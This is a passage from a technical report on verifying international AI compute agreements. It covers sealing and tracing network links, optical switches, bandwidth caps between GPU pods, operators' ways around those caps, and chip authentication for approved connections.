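The most reliable way to close a port is to remove it. Operators can order servers without unneeded network cards, or take the cards out before an inspector seals the case. Many ports are built into a switch or a mainboard, so the verifier has to block them instead. Disabling a port in software isn't enough, because the prover controls the settings. An empty transceiver socket needs a physical cover with a seal that shows whether anyone has removed the cover. Service ports, such as USB and serial connectors, need the same treatment because they may give access to the machine's settings.

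Blocking sockets one at a time takes a lot of work. The operator in the earlier example, who declared 40 servers in a system built for 48, would have 896 empty switch ports to block. An inspector could instead seal a plate across the front of each switch, or seal the door of each switch rack. This requires fewer seals, but technicians have to break one whenever they want to reach a working link behind the plate or door.

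Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that unplugging cables would work to restrict links between groups of chips, though perhaps not as a long-term solution. They would add random inspections and security cameras to detect changes, and monitor the supply of network equipment in case someone has altered a cable to carry more data than it should. None of this helps if the operator has hidden a radio transmitter in the unit, so they suggest a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

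For each permitted cable, the verifier records a serial number and the port at each end, and fits a bracket over the plug so that nobody can unplug the cable without breaking a seal. Some optical cables have transceivers permanently attached at both ends. These leave no fibre connector to inspect, but when one transceiver fails, the technician has to replace the whole cable.

### Conduits for classified lines

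The US government has long protected unencrypted cables that run through areas where some people lack the clearance to see the data. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets security standards for government systems that handle classified information, sets out the rules in *Protected Distribution Systems (PDS)* (2015). A protected distribution system consists of a conduit with its locks, seals and inspections. It is meant to detect attempts to reach the cable more than to prevent them. CNSS prefers encryption where possible.

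The standard version inside a building is a hardened carrier, made of steel pipe, tubing or ducting. Installers seal every joint all the way round, for example with a weld or epoxy, and usually leave 2.5 centimetres between the conduit and the wall so that an inspector can see all sides. Technicians reach the cable through metal boxes with a special lock or a numbered seal. The ends of the line must be in a controlled area or inside a locked box.

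Before approval, inspectors record the route and the position of every box and joint in drawings or photographs. If they have the equipment, they also measure the electrical properties of the line. On later visits, inspectors compare their findings with these records, check the numbers on the seals and look inside the boxes.

CNSS requires an alarm if inspectors can't see the conduit, such as when it runs under a raised floor or above a ceiling, as cables in data centres often do. The alarm must detect any attempt to penetrate the conduit and report it to an office staffed around the clock, and guards must be able to arrive within 15 minutes. Some systems use spare fibres in the cable as the sensor, since movement disturbs the light inside them. A US defence checklist from June 2026, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Protected Distribution System (PDS) Construction* (2026), still accepts testing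 the alarm at least once a week in place of daily visual inspections.

These rules assume that the line's owner, who installs and maintains the conduit, wants to protect it from others. With governed compute, the operator might be the one who wants to change a link. A verifier who used the same kind of conduit would therefore also need to receive the alarms directly and send their own inspectors, because the operator's guards are unlikely to stop their employer.

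### Fibre seals from nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors face a more similar problem, because they work in facilities that belong to the party they are checking. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*, an IAEA handbook from around 2011, describes a sealing system as a container, a seal and something that attaches the seal, such as a wire or fibre. Inspectors have to examine all three, including the container's welds and the rest of its surface. According to the handbook, seals offer no physical protection.

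The COBRA seal uses a loop of many thin plastic fibres, which the inspector threads through the lid or door and closes in a small plastic body. According to *Material Sealing and Monitoring* (Hymel, 2014), a blade in the body cuts into the bundle and blocks some of the fibres at random. When the inspector shines light into the loop, the fibre ends form a unique pattern of bright and dark points. A photograph taken at installation serves as the baseline. If someone has replaced the seal, the pattern no longer matches, but the inspector can't tell when the replacement happened.

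The IAEA's electronic seal, EOSS, sends a pulse of light around a loop of single-mode fibre about every 125 milliseconds and records the date, time and duration of each opening. The IAEA wrote that there was no known way to splice the fibre between two pulses. This judgement is about 15 years old, so a verifier would need to test it again before relying on it. The operator's staff can attach the seal themselves, as long as an inspector verifies it before anyone detaches it.

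A large AI hall has far too many connectors to seal individually. The IAEA used about 30,000 passive seals (which need no power) and 2,000 electronic ones per year around 2006, according to Hymel. A cluster like Colossus, with 25,000 eight-GPU servers, has 200,000 compute links and so 400,000 link ends, more than twelve times the IAEA's yearly total. Sealing one cover over the back of each server would reduce the server side to 25,000 seals. An EOSS loop can be more than a kilometre long, so a single loop could run through the covers of an entire row. The seal would then record when someone opened the row but not which server they touched.

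### Locating a change along a fibre

Seals protect the ends of a fibre and the boxes along its route. Technicians check the glass in between with an optical time-domain reflectometer, which sends a short pulse of light into one end and measures the light that returns over time. Glass scatters a tiny part of the light backwards along its whole length, so an undisturbed fibre returns a weak, steadily falling signal. A connector reflects more light and appears as a spike. A tight bend lets light escape, so the signal drops at that point, usually without a spike.

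The time of the return gives the position:

distance = speed of light in the fibre × time / 2

Dividing by two accounts for the light travelling there and back. Light covers about 0.2 metres per nanosecond in glass, so a reflection that arrives after 400 nanoseconds comes from a point 40 metres away.

The length of the pulse limits the resolution. With a 10-nanosecond pulse, two features less than about a metre apart blur together. With a 1-microsecond pulse, which a long link between sites might need, the limit is about 100 metres. But shorter pulses contain less light, which makes small losses harder to see. A strong reflection can also briefly blind the detector and hide the next stretch of fibre. Inside a hall, where a link may be 30 metres long and pass through several connectors, the verifier needs very short pulses.

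Ordinary maintenance changes the readings too. Cleaning a connector alters its reflection, a replacement cable of a different length shifts everything behind it, and moving a bundle changes its bends. The verifier's own passive taps, which divert some of the light to a monitor, also cause loss, so the baseline should include them. After each repair, someone has to record a new baseline and check that the readings changed only where the technician was supposed to be working. Otherwise, the new baseline could include an unauthorised change and make it look normal.

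A brief interruption is weaker evidence of tampering than a lasting change in the reflections. Khashab and colleagues simulated a network of about 64,000 endpoints in which links dropped out ten times per minute, or 14,400 times per day, a rate based on conservative worst-case estimates from real clusters. CNSS tells users who suspect tampering to stop using the line, where practical, until someone has assessed it. An AI operator who did this for every dropped link would get little training done.

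The table compares what these measures detect and what inspectors have to do. For the conduits, it gives the range of intervals that CNSS prescribes for different levels of secrecy and threat.

| Measure | What it detects | What it requires from inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened conduit | Visible damage, opened boxes, changed route | Up to four visual checks a day at random times; one to four thorough inspections a year |
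| Alarmed conduit | Attempted penetration, as it happens | Alarm tests daily to monthly; a staffed office and a quick response |
| Passive fibre seal | A replaced or damaged seal, at the next visit | Regular visits with a reader and the original photograph |
| Electronic fibre seal | Each opening, with time and duration | Someone to read the records and change the batteries every two years |
| Reflectometry | New joints, bends, losses and changes in length | A trusted instrument and a new baseline after each repair |

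None of them shows whether the device at the far end is the right one, which requires authentication.

### Openings in a tamper-detecting enclosure

Each permitted cable also needs a hole in the sealed unit. An enclosure that detects tampering needs sensors over its whole surface. In EOSS, for example, the inside of the housing is lined with a foil of very fine wires to detect drilling. The hole interrupts this protection, and a loose fit could leave room for a tool or a second wire. The designer has to make the opening as tight as possible, bond the cable to the wall and continue the sensor layer around it. Even with a perfect fit, data and commands can still enter through the cable.

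EOSS shows how a small secure device can handle power and maintenance. Its main batteries sit in an outer housing, so IAEA staff can replace them without opening the protected electronics. Opening the inner housing deletes the secret keys that authenticate the seal's messages, and a separate internal battery powers the deletion if the main supply is gone. The IAEA's newer surveillance cameras similarly keep all sensitive parts in a sealed core, and third parties can replace other parts without compromising the authenticity of the data.

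Cooling is harder. EOSS runs for two years on two AA batteries, so it uses roughly a thousandth of a watt and can lose its heat through the case. Tom's Hardware reported a figure of 145 kilowatts for a GB200 rack, and that much heat has to be removed by liquid or a large flow of air. The IAEA devices therefore provide no tested design for a coolant opening. A designer could borrow from the rules for conduits and use rigid metal pipes welded to the enclosure, with a grille inside that lets liquid through but stops a cable. A designer could also build a metal plate into the wall and cool it from outside, so that no liquid enters the sealed space. Either design would need testing against determined attackers.

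### Optical switches that change the connections

All of these measures assume that a fibre always leads to the same place. An optical circuit switch breaks this assumption because it steers light from one fibre into another, for example with tiny mirrors, without reading the packets. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leaf-centric Logical Topology Design for OCS-based GPU Clusters*, describe clusters in which such switches replace the top tier of ordinary ones. They write that making a circuit between two spine switches is equivalent to adding a direct link between them.

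George, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RADICAL*, connected four GPU servers through an experimental optical switch. Software linked the servers in pairs and changed the pairs every 30 seconds, cycling through three arrangements so that each server was connected to each of the others in turn. The researchers trained six small language models, one for each pair of servers, for more than five hours. The connections changed about 600 times without anyone moving a cable. An inspector checking seals, cable labels and port counts would have seen no change.

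In a separate measurement of 150 changes, each took between 316 and 380 milliseconds. Control equipment and transceivers re-establishing their links took up most of this time, while the light itself switched in about a third of a millisecond. The setup was small, with older GPUs and links of only 25 Gb/s, so it is weak evidence of performance in a large cluster. But it shows that a verifier can't infer the connections from the cables. The switch lost between 3.2 and 6.8 decibels depending on the path, so a baseline of light levels from one arrangement wouldn't fit another.

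The verifier therefore has to control the switch's configuration as well as its seals. This means approving a set of permitted connections, restricting who can load a new set, and checking the actual light paths against a log that the operator can't edit. In the experiment by George and colleagues, one server controlled the switch, so sealing only the switch would not have been enough.

Operators have good reasons to reconfigure their networks, though banning all changes would be simpler. Han and colleagues note that some designs reconfigure the network for every new job. *ACOS* (2026) proposes networks of small, cheap optical switches that can route around broken GPUs. It calculates that if 0.1 percent of GPUs are faulty, a cluster with 1,024 active GPUs would still have an over 99.9 percent chance of forming a complete network. Small switches might also help the verifier. A switch can only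 join fibres that are plugged into it, so if an operator gave each group of servers its own switches and ran no fibres between the groups, no software setting could connect them.

### Repairing sealed links

Optical links fail often enough that the operator needs a plan for opening the seals. At Alibaba, 0.057 percent of the links between network cards and their first switch fail each month, according to production data cited in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). At this rate, 114 of the 200,000 links in the Colossus-sized cluster would fail each month, or almost four a day. Optics account for 6.7 percent of all training failures, according to Alibaba figures cited in *SHIFT* (2025).

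Araujo and colleagues largely ignore failed links between leaf and spine switches and repair them at low priority, because traffic moves to other paths. The verifier could therefore seal these fibres firmly and have technicians repair them in batches during scheduled visits. A failing transceiver on a network card is more urgent, because it takes down all of the card's ports at once and the training job can't work around the failure. This transceiver is at the sealed server's end of the link, so technicians need the quickest access to the connectors that matter most to the verifier.

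One solution is to shut down the affected server until the next inspection. With monthly visits, the average wait would be half a month. Each server has eight links, so the share of servers idle at any time would be:

8 × 0.057% × 0.5 ≈ 0.23%

That is about 57 of the 25,000 servers, which seems tolerable. However, the calculation leaves out failures of GPUs, memory and other parts inside the seal, and assumes the operator has spare servers to take over.

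The other solution is to let the operator make repairs between visits. The transceivers would sit in an outer compartment with an electronic seal, and the protected hardware behind them would stay closed. Technicians would open the compartment, swap the module for an approved one and keep the old one for the inspector. With about four openings a day, the verifier would have to match each one to an independent record of a failure, since an unauthorised opening would otherwise look like routine work. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) reports that co-packaged links fail about five times less often, but that technicians can't replace the optical engine separately. Co-packaged optics would therefore mean fewer openings, but each would be more expensive.

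## Capping the bandwidth that crosses the boundary

Even when a verifier has listed, sealed and traced every cable, the permitted ones can carry gradients as well as answers to users. An interconnect limit therefore caps the data rate between pods, which are groups of chips with unrestricted links among themselves and restricted links to all others. If the cap is low enough, the pods can't exchange gradients fast enough to train a large model together, but each pod can still run a finished model.

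### From the Fixed Set to limited pods

Kulp and colleagues introduced this idea as the Fixed Set in a 2024 RAND paper. A chip in a Fixed Set can communicate at high bandwidth only with a small, fixed group of other chips. Unlike the 2022 US export threshold, a Fixed Set therefore also limits the number of connected chips. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the manufacturer would authorise the members in advance. The chips would check for unauthorised changes, such as modified firmware or an additional chip, and stop working if they detected any. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, lists selling chips in fixed sets as one way to meet security conditions for exports.

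Chips in large clusters fail regularly, so the owner of a Fixed Set needs a way to replace them. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether a manufacturer can allow this securely, since a procedure that admits a replacement chip might also admit an extra one. They describe a more flexible alternative in which a regulator can raise or lower a cap on the number of connected chips or on their total bandwidth. This makes repairs and policy changes easier, but an attacker could also target the instruction that raises the cap.

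Under both designs, an operator could join several pods by compromising only a few devices. In data parallelism, the chips in a pod can combine their gradients before anything leaves the pod, so one device can send the result for all of them. With so few devices to compromise, the operator could spend a lot on each. The verifier has to protect every device that could serve as a bridge, including the server's main processor, which has its own connection to the accelerators.

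Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea to chips already in use. They would put special network equipment around each pod, with a physical switch that allows either normal speeds, such as 400 Gb/s, or only about 1 Mb/s. An inspector can check the switch's position in person or by camera, without access to the operator's code, model weights or data. The random inspections, supply-chain checks and radio shielding described earlier would serve to rule out other connections. The operator can easily reverse the arrangement, which is useful if the rules change but offers little protection if a government decides to leave the agreement.

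### How low the cap has to be

Scher and Thiergart aim to slow large training runs about a hundredfold. Their example is based on Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. Meta mostly trained it with each copy spread over 128 H100 GPUs, so Scher and Thiergart assume pods of 128 chips. At two bytes per parameter, the gradient is about 810 gigabytes, and each pod has to send and receive that much every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in each direction. For inference, a pod of the same size needs to receive only about 85 kilobytes per second (KB/s) of prompts, so training requires about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

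They then allow for an operator who tries to get around the cap. They assume that the pods exchange gradients a hundred times less often and compress them by a factor of one hundred, which leaves 8.1 gigabytes every 620 seconds, or 13.1 megabytes per second (MB/s). A cap of 1 Mb/s, which is 125 KB/s, gives the intended slowdown:

13.1 MB/s / 125 KB/s ≈ 105

An operator could also use pipeline parallelism, which splits a very large model into groups of consecutive layers and places each group in a different pod. The pods then exchange intermediate results for each token, which are far smaller than a full gradient. In Scher and Thiergart's example, each token requires sending 5,000 16-bit numbers, so a 125 KB/s link can carry 12.5 tokens per second. Even with hundredfold compression, it would carry 1,250 tokens per second, compared with the 2.6 million that Meta's cluster processed.

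Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, make a similar estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The gradient for one exchange is:

671 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 terabytes

If each training step takes 10 seconds, a pod has to send and receive about 134 GB/s. For inference, they assume that a GPU processes at most about 10,000 tokens per second and that a token takes up two bytes. A unit of 72 GPUs then needs:

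72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 MB/s

The gap is nearly a factor of 100,000. At 1 MB/s, sending one such gradient would take about 15.5 days, so the pods could complete only 23 exchanges in a year, while ordinary training needs many thousands. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the gradient is 16 gigabytes, and one exchange at that rate takes about 4.4 hours.

These estimates assume that the operator sends bare tokens. At DeepSeek's published rate, 72 GPUs generating answers would produce 133,000 tokens per second, or 33 MB/s if each token left the pod in its own formatted message, as in the earlier chat-service estimate. The operator would have to add the formatting outside the pod to stay below the cap. This is a modest software change, but it requires equipment outside the boundary, which the verifier also has to account for.

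The two papers' caps are easy to confuse because one is in megabytes and the other in megabits. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested 1 MB/s, which is eight times the 1 Mb/s that Scher and Thiergart suggested. A 1 MB/s cap would slow the compressed training run in Scher and Thiergart's example only thirteenfold.

Either cap also applies to links that seemed harmless when the concern was ordinary training. Even a slow out-of-band management port can carry about 125 MB/s, 125 times the higher of the two caps, so the verifier has to cap the combined bandwidth of all links crossing the pod's boundary.

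### An experiment with four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea in July 2026 on two servers, each with two A100 GPUs, joined by a single 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. A program on each server recorded how much data passed through the network card and sent the readings to a central database. They propose that the prover and verifier first agree on a limit. The prover would then install the verifier's monitoring software and attest that it covers all the links, and the verifier would check the readings.

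The experiments included two training jobs across the servers, one on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and one on a small Mixtral model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. They also included three kinds of inference: generating text with a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, images with Stable Diffusion XL, and five-second videos with Wan2.2.

| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
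|---|---|
| Training, both models | 2–3 GB/s, averaged over five minutes |
| Text generation | about 10 KB/s |
| Image generation | peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Video generation | short bursts with longer gaps, below 1 MB/s |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose 1 MB/s as the limit because it separates the two groups. A hard cap at that rate would make the training jobs 2,000 to 3,000 times slower if they kept exchanging the same amount of data. The monitoring system also raises an alarm when more than 2 GB cross the link within an hour.

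Image generation came close to the limit even though the servers received only one request every two seconds. Even if all four GPUs were producing images, a 72-GPU pod with the same output per GPU would peak at about 12.6 MB/s. Sending images at 700 KB/s for an hour would also total 2.5 GB and set off the volume alarm. A cap of 1 MB/s per pod therefore suits text much better than images. Scher and Thiergart anticipated this problem and suggested that most pods handle only text, while a few operate under a higher cap and closer oversight.

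Loading a model also exceeded the limit, since the servers must receive all the parameters before they can answer anything. At 1 MB/s, a model with 70 billion two-byte parameters would take 39 hours to load. Scher and Thiergart propose a lower cap, under which the largest Llama 3.1 model would take 75 days. They would let the operator occasionally switch a pod to full speed, for example once every 48 hours.

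Such a window could also carry gradients. At 400 Gb/s, the 810 gigabytes of the Llama example would pass in about 16 seconds. However, a pod would complete about 28,000 training steps between windows, far more than the few hundred between exchanges in the experiments described below. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending the model through a server that the verifier trusts, which would check the file before passing it on. They also note that loading a model moves data in only one direction, while training requires traffic in both.

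To imitate an operator trying to evade the limit, they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each server started from the same parameters, w_start, and trained its own copy for 500 steps without contacting the other. It then calculated how far its parameters had moved:

Δ_i = w_start − w_i

The servers averaged these differences, used the average to update the shared model and began the next 500 steps. In the baseline run, where the servers exchanged data at every step, more than 10 terabytes crossed the link. DiLoCo reduced this to about 100 gigabytes. This traffic came in occasional bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, well above the limit, and the alarm detected them.

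This result shows that the alarm detects an uncompressed DiLoCo run whose operator makes no effort to slow the transfers. It is less informative about a hard cap. At 1 MB/s, each exchange of 16 gigabytes takes 4.4 hours. If 500 steps took an hour of computing and the servers waited for every exchange, the run would take about 5.4 times as long. For a model this small, DiLoCo alone brings the slowdown far below the hundredfold target.

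The experiment's greatest limitation is that the monitoring software runs on the prover's own servers, so the prover can change both the measurements and the reports. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version trivial to spoof and present it as a way of building confidence within one country, where the parties have some trust in each other. The software monitors the main Ethernet card and the internal connections to the GPUs but not the management network. It takes a reading only every 15 seconds, so the rate alarm can miss short bursts, although the hourly count still includes them.

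The hardware was also small and old compared with a production cluster, and the models fitted on one or two GPUs. The test did not cover research experiments, which account for a significant share of chip use and may look like neither ordinary training nor ordinary inference. It is good evidence of the basic gap between training and text generation, which the calculations also predict, but weak evidence for any particular threshold.

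### Taking the meter out of the prover's hands

A separate device between the server and the network would remove the most obvious weakness. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo made a prototype in 2026 that limits bandwidth at each server tray with data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processors and software. They regard its success as support for the approach. According to NVIDIA's *Networking Solutions*, one current DPU, the BlueField-3, can process traffic at 400 Gb/s, so the same device could enforce a low cap and also handle full-speed traffic during the periods when it is permitted.

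AMD describes a way to install its DPU so that all traffic passes through the card and the server's slot supplies only power. The server needs no driver or monitoring program, and administrators control the card over the network. If a verifier used a DPU this way, the prover could not change the bandwidth cap from the server's operating system. The prover's administrators could still change it if they controlled the management network, so the verifier would need sole authority over the card's settings and a seal around the card and its cables.

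A cap on each tray is also weaker than the same cap on each pod. NVLink joins the 18 trays of an NVL72 rack without using the capped network cards, so the 72 GPUs would remain one pod. If each tray could send 1 MB/s, the pod could send 18 MB/s, and the 1.34-terabyte gradient would take about 21 hours instead of 15.5 days. A rule for network cards would need to divide the allowance among all the cards that serve one scale-up group.

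### How much training fits inside one pod

An interconnect limit has no effect on training that takes place entirely inside a pod. The Llama figures give an idea of how much this could be. Each pod of 128 H100s processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or 131,072 tokens, in 6.2 seconds. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter and token, a standard rule that Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, also uses. The rate per chip is therefore:

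6 × 405 billion × 131,072 / (6.2 s × 128) ≈ 4.0 × 10¹⁴ operations per second

NVIDIA rates the H100 at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for this kind of arithmetic, so the utilization is about 40 percent. The table shows what pods of different sizes could do in a year at this rate. The figures for other models and legal thresholds come from Rahman.

| Chips in the pod | Operations in one year | For comparison |
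|---|---|---|
| 72 | 9.1 × 10²³ | Just below 10²⁴, the ceiling in one proposed international agreement |
| 128 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | About half of DeepSeek-V3 |
| 9,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | About three times the largest Llama 3.1 model, and above California's threshold of 10²⁶ |

A bandwidth cap around a group of 72 H100s would keep a year's training just under the strictest of these thresholds. A cap around a group of 9,000 chips, roughly the size of Google's largest TPU pods, would allow a frontier-scale run. Google's chips run at a different speed from the H100, but that difference is small compared with the 125-fold difference in group size.

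Faster chips change all of these figures. If each chip in a 72-chip pod trained 3.6 times as fast as an H100, the pod could do as much training within a year as DeepSeek-V3 required. A rule that fixed the number of chips would therefore weaken with every hardware generation. Better training methods would have a similar effect because developers would need fewer operations for the same capability.

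Smaller pods limit training more but make large models harder to serve. DeepSeek's inference system, described earlier, has 176 GPUs, and the servers that process prompts must send intermediate results to the servers that generate answers. These results are much larger than the text itself, so a bandwidth cap between the two groups could make the system unusable. Neither this system nor Huawei's, which uses 160 accelerators to generate answers, would fit in a pod of 72 or 128 chips.

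Scher and Thiergart recognise that limits would have to match how developers serve models, and a verifier could respond by approving larger pods. At the H100's rate, a pod of 176 chips could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, less than training DeepSeek-V3 required. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer of them can hold the same model. A rack of 72 GPUs in AMD's Helios design has 31 terabytes, more than twice as much as 176 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment can't show whether the cap would work for such systems, because its text model ran on one server and the tests left out the reuse of stored intermediate results.

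### Training with fewer and smaller exchanges

Interconnect limits depend on a gap in traffic that researchers are trying to close for other reasons. Developers want to combine chips at several sites, and volunteers want to train models over the internet. Both benefit from methods that communicate less often, compress the data they send, or keep computing during the transfer.

The original DiLoCo work got good results with 500 steps between exchanges on a model of only 150 million parameters. In a later test with 1.1 billion parameters, which Scher and Thiergart also cite, 125 steps gave slightly worse results than ordinary training, and 500 steps gave worse results still. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) exchanges one part of the model at a time while the chips keep working. Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) lets different types of chip work together without waiting for one another.

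Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained with such methods, provides more evidence at a larger scale. Its developers reduced the size of each exchange by a factor of 146 with negligible loss of quality, according to Rahman, and the chips spent 94.5 percent of their time computing. This exceeds the factor of 100 compression in Scher and Thiergart's example.

Rahman used results like these to build a simulator of training across many small sites. Each site has the computing power of at most 16 H100s and an ordinary internet connection of 100 Mb/s. In the simulation, 34 sites with hardware costing about $31 million could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations within two years, at about three times the cost of training in one place. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion. Because memory at each site limits the size of the model, the smaller run would only match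 a well-designed central run of 6.4 × 10²⁴ operations, and the larger one a run of 2.1 × 10²⁵.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin reply that an ordinary internet connection is much faster than the cap they have in mind. Rahman's 100 Mb/s is 12.5 times the limit in their experiment and 100 times the limit Scher and Thiergart suggested. The next table shows how much these lower caps help, with each entry giving the time to send one exchange in one direction. The last row applies Covenant-72B's compression factor to the 16-bit gradient of the 671-billion-parameter model, a combination that nobody in these studies has tried.

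| Exchange | At 100 Mb/s | At 1 MB/s | At 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 16 GB | 21 minutes | 4.4 hours | 1.5 days |
| 671 billion parameters, 1.34 TB | 30 hours | 15.5 days | 124 days |
| 671 billion parameters, compressed to 9.2 GB | 12 minutes | 2.6 hours | 20 hours |

Suppose the pods train the larger model for 500 steps of 10 seconds between compressed exchanges, and continue computing while they send. The 500 steps take about 1.4 hours. At 1 MB/s, the exchange takes 2.6 hours, so the run would take less than twice as long as it would without a cap. At 1 Mb/s, it would take about 15 times as long. With only 20 steps between exchanges, the run at 1 MB/s would take 46 times as long. The cap's effect therefore depends heavily on how long the copies can train apart before the model's performance gets worse.

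Rahman's simulator estimates the efficiency that remains after H steps between exchanges as:

η_H = 1 − α × log₁₀(H)

For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05. With 500 steps, the formula gives a loss of about 13 percent, which a determined operator would probably accept. But the formula extrapolates from experiments on smaller models. The calculation also assumes that heavy compression still works after 500 steps, and that the combined update from all the pods is as compact as each pod's own. If either assumption fails, the slowdown will be greater.

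Averaging also becomes less effective as the number of copies grows, because copies trained on different data diverge. This is the largest loss in most of Rahman's scenarios. Efficiency falls from about 60 percent with 7 sites to 37 percent with 34. Rack-sized pods would reduce this loss, since the 544 chips at those 34 sites would fit into eight pods of 72. Larger pods would also ease the memory shortage. In the simulation, a site with 16 GH200 chips and up to 2.3 terabytes of memory trains a model with 160 billion parameters. At the same ratio, the 31 terabytes in a Helios rack would be enough for a model with about two trillion parameters.

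Rahman recommends that governments require registration of clusters above a certain amount of memory, as well as those above a certain computing speed. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists the same measure as a possible response. It also lists a lower size threshold, which would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive. These proposals concern clusters that nobody monitors. A verifier could also limit memory in governed pods, but large models also need that memory for inference.

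The verifier could also set a separate cap for each direction. At DeepSeek's published rate, a pod of 72 GPUs that only writes answers sends about 0.27 MB/s of bare tokens. A cap at that rate would stretch the compressed exchange to about 9.6 hours, even if the pod could receive data much faster. Compressing the tokens further would allow a lower cap, and Scher and Thiergart expect that they can be compressed considerably. They think the gap between tokens and gradients will probably remain, but that verifiers may have to adjust the limits over time. On the published evidence, a cap of 1 MB/s is enough against ordinary training but leaves little margin against the best low-communication methods.

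### Reinforcement learning and small updates

Much of the computing in reinforcement learning is inference, used to generate the model's attempts at tasks. Pods under an interconnect limit could generate these attempts at full speed and send them out as text, which the cap permits. Scher and Thiergart raise the same concern about synthetic data. If developers came to spend most of their computing power generating high-quality training text, the cap would not affect most of the work.

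The cap would still slow the return path, because the pods that generate attempts need new parameters after each update, as in the TensorHub system described earlier. At 1 MB/s, the full parameters of a 671-billion-parameter model would take 15.5 days to reach each pod. An operator could update the pods less often, but the attempts would then come from an increasingly outdated model. The July experiment did not address how much this would reduce the benefit.

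Fine-tuning only a few weights weakens this protection. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), developers leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small set of additional ones. If that set were 0.1 percent as large as the 671-billion-parameter model, an update would be 1.34 gigabytes and take 22 minutes to cross a 1 MB/s link. The pods could then run reinforcement learning with frequent small updates and stay below the cap.

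These methods normally start from an already trained model, so a cap could still make it hard to build a new large model from scratch. That may be enough for an agreement that limits only pre-training, but not for one that also restricts later improvements, for example through the proposed ceiling of 10²³ operations on fine-tuning that Rahman cites. At the H100's training rate, a single 72-chip pod would reach that ceiling in about 40 days without any outside link. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave both reinforcement learning and LoRA to future work, including the question of how much capability an operator could gain through reinforcement learning under a cap.

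## Controlling which devices may connect: authentication and encryption

A bandwidth cap limits how much data leaves a pod but not where the data goes. Seals can show that nobody has moved a fibre, but an optical switch or a new entry in a forwarding table can send its traffic to a different machine. If a governed chip uses cryptography to exchange data only with partners that prove their identity, the verifier doesn't have to trust the cables and switches in between. Someone could still reroute the traffic to an unapproved server, but that server couldn't read it, and the chip would discard anything the server sent back.

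### How an authenticated link works

Suppose accelerators A and B need to exchange gradients through switches that the verifier doesn't trust. They set up the link in six steps.

1. **Device identity.** The manufacturer stores a different private key in each chip. A chip can sign messages with this key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not forge one. In NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the key is fused into the silicon and never exposed to software, firmware or the host computer, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

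2. **Certificate.** The manufacturer signs a short document stating that a certain public key belongs to a certain chip. B can check A's certificate without contacting anyone, because B already holds the manufacturer's public key.

3. **Challenge.** Certificates aren't secret, so another device could present a copy of A's. B therefore sends A a new random number, and A signs it. A can also sign a record of its firmware and settings, which is called attestation. B then answers a challenge from A.

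4. **Session key.** A chooses a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, where g and p are public numbers. B chooses b and sends gᵇ mod p. Both can now calculate gᵃᵇ mod p, while an eavesdropper who has seen both messages can't feasibly do so. This is a Diffie-Hellman exchange. A and B also sign their messages so that a device between them can't substitute its own.

5. **Encrypted traffic.** A and B use the shared secret to encrypt their data and to add a tag to each message. The tag depends on the key and the whole message, so B can detect any change.

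6. **Refusal.** A device that can't answer the challenge gets no session key, and B drops its messages because their tags are wrong.

A valid certificate isn't enough for the last step, because every genuine chip from the same manufacturer has one. B also needs a list of approved partners and must have no mode that accepts unauthenticated traffic.

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe most of these steps for the connection between a GPU and its server's main processor. The GPU encrypts with AES-GCM, a widely used algorithm that turns the key and a counter into a stream of random-looking bits and combines this stream with the data:

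encrypted data = data ⊕ stream(key, counter)

The operation ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The counter has to change with every message, because if the sender used the same counter twice with one key, an eavesdropper could combine the two encrypted messages and cancel out the stream. The receiver keeps its own count, so a recorded message fails the check if someone sends it again.

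### Enforcing a fixed set

The Fixed Set proposal would confine a chip's fast links to a small group of chips. To enforce this, each chip could store a signed list of its group's public keys. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using encrypted connections both to check which accelerators form a cluster and to limit their number.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a procedure for controlling which devices may connect. The operator first declares which devices will send data to which others. A small trusted processor beside each accelerator then obtains the public keys of its partners, either from a table on the device or from an outside governance service. The service can refuse the request or limit bandwidth and time. Each sender generates one session key, encrypts it separately for every approved partner, and sends each partner its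 encrypted copy. The partners can check the approval again before they load the key.

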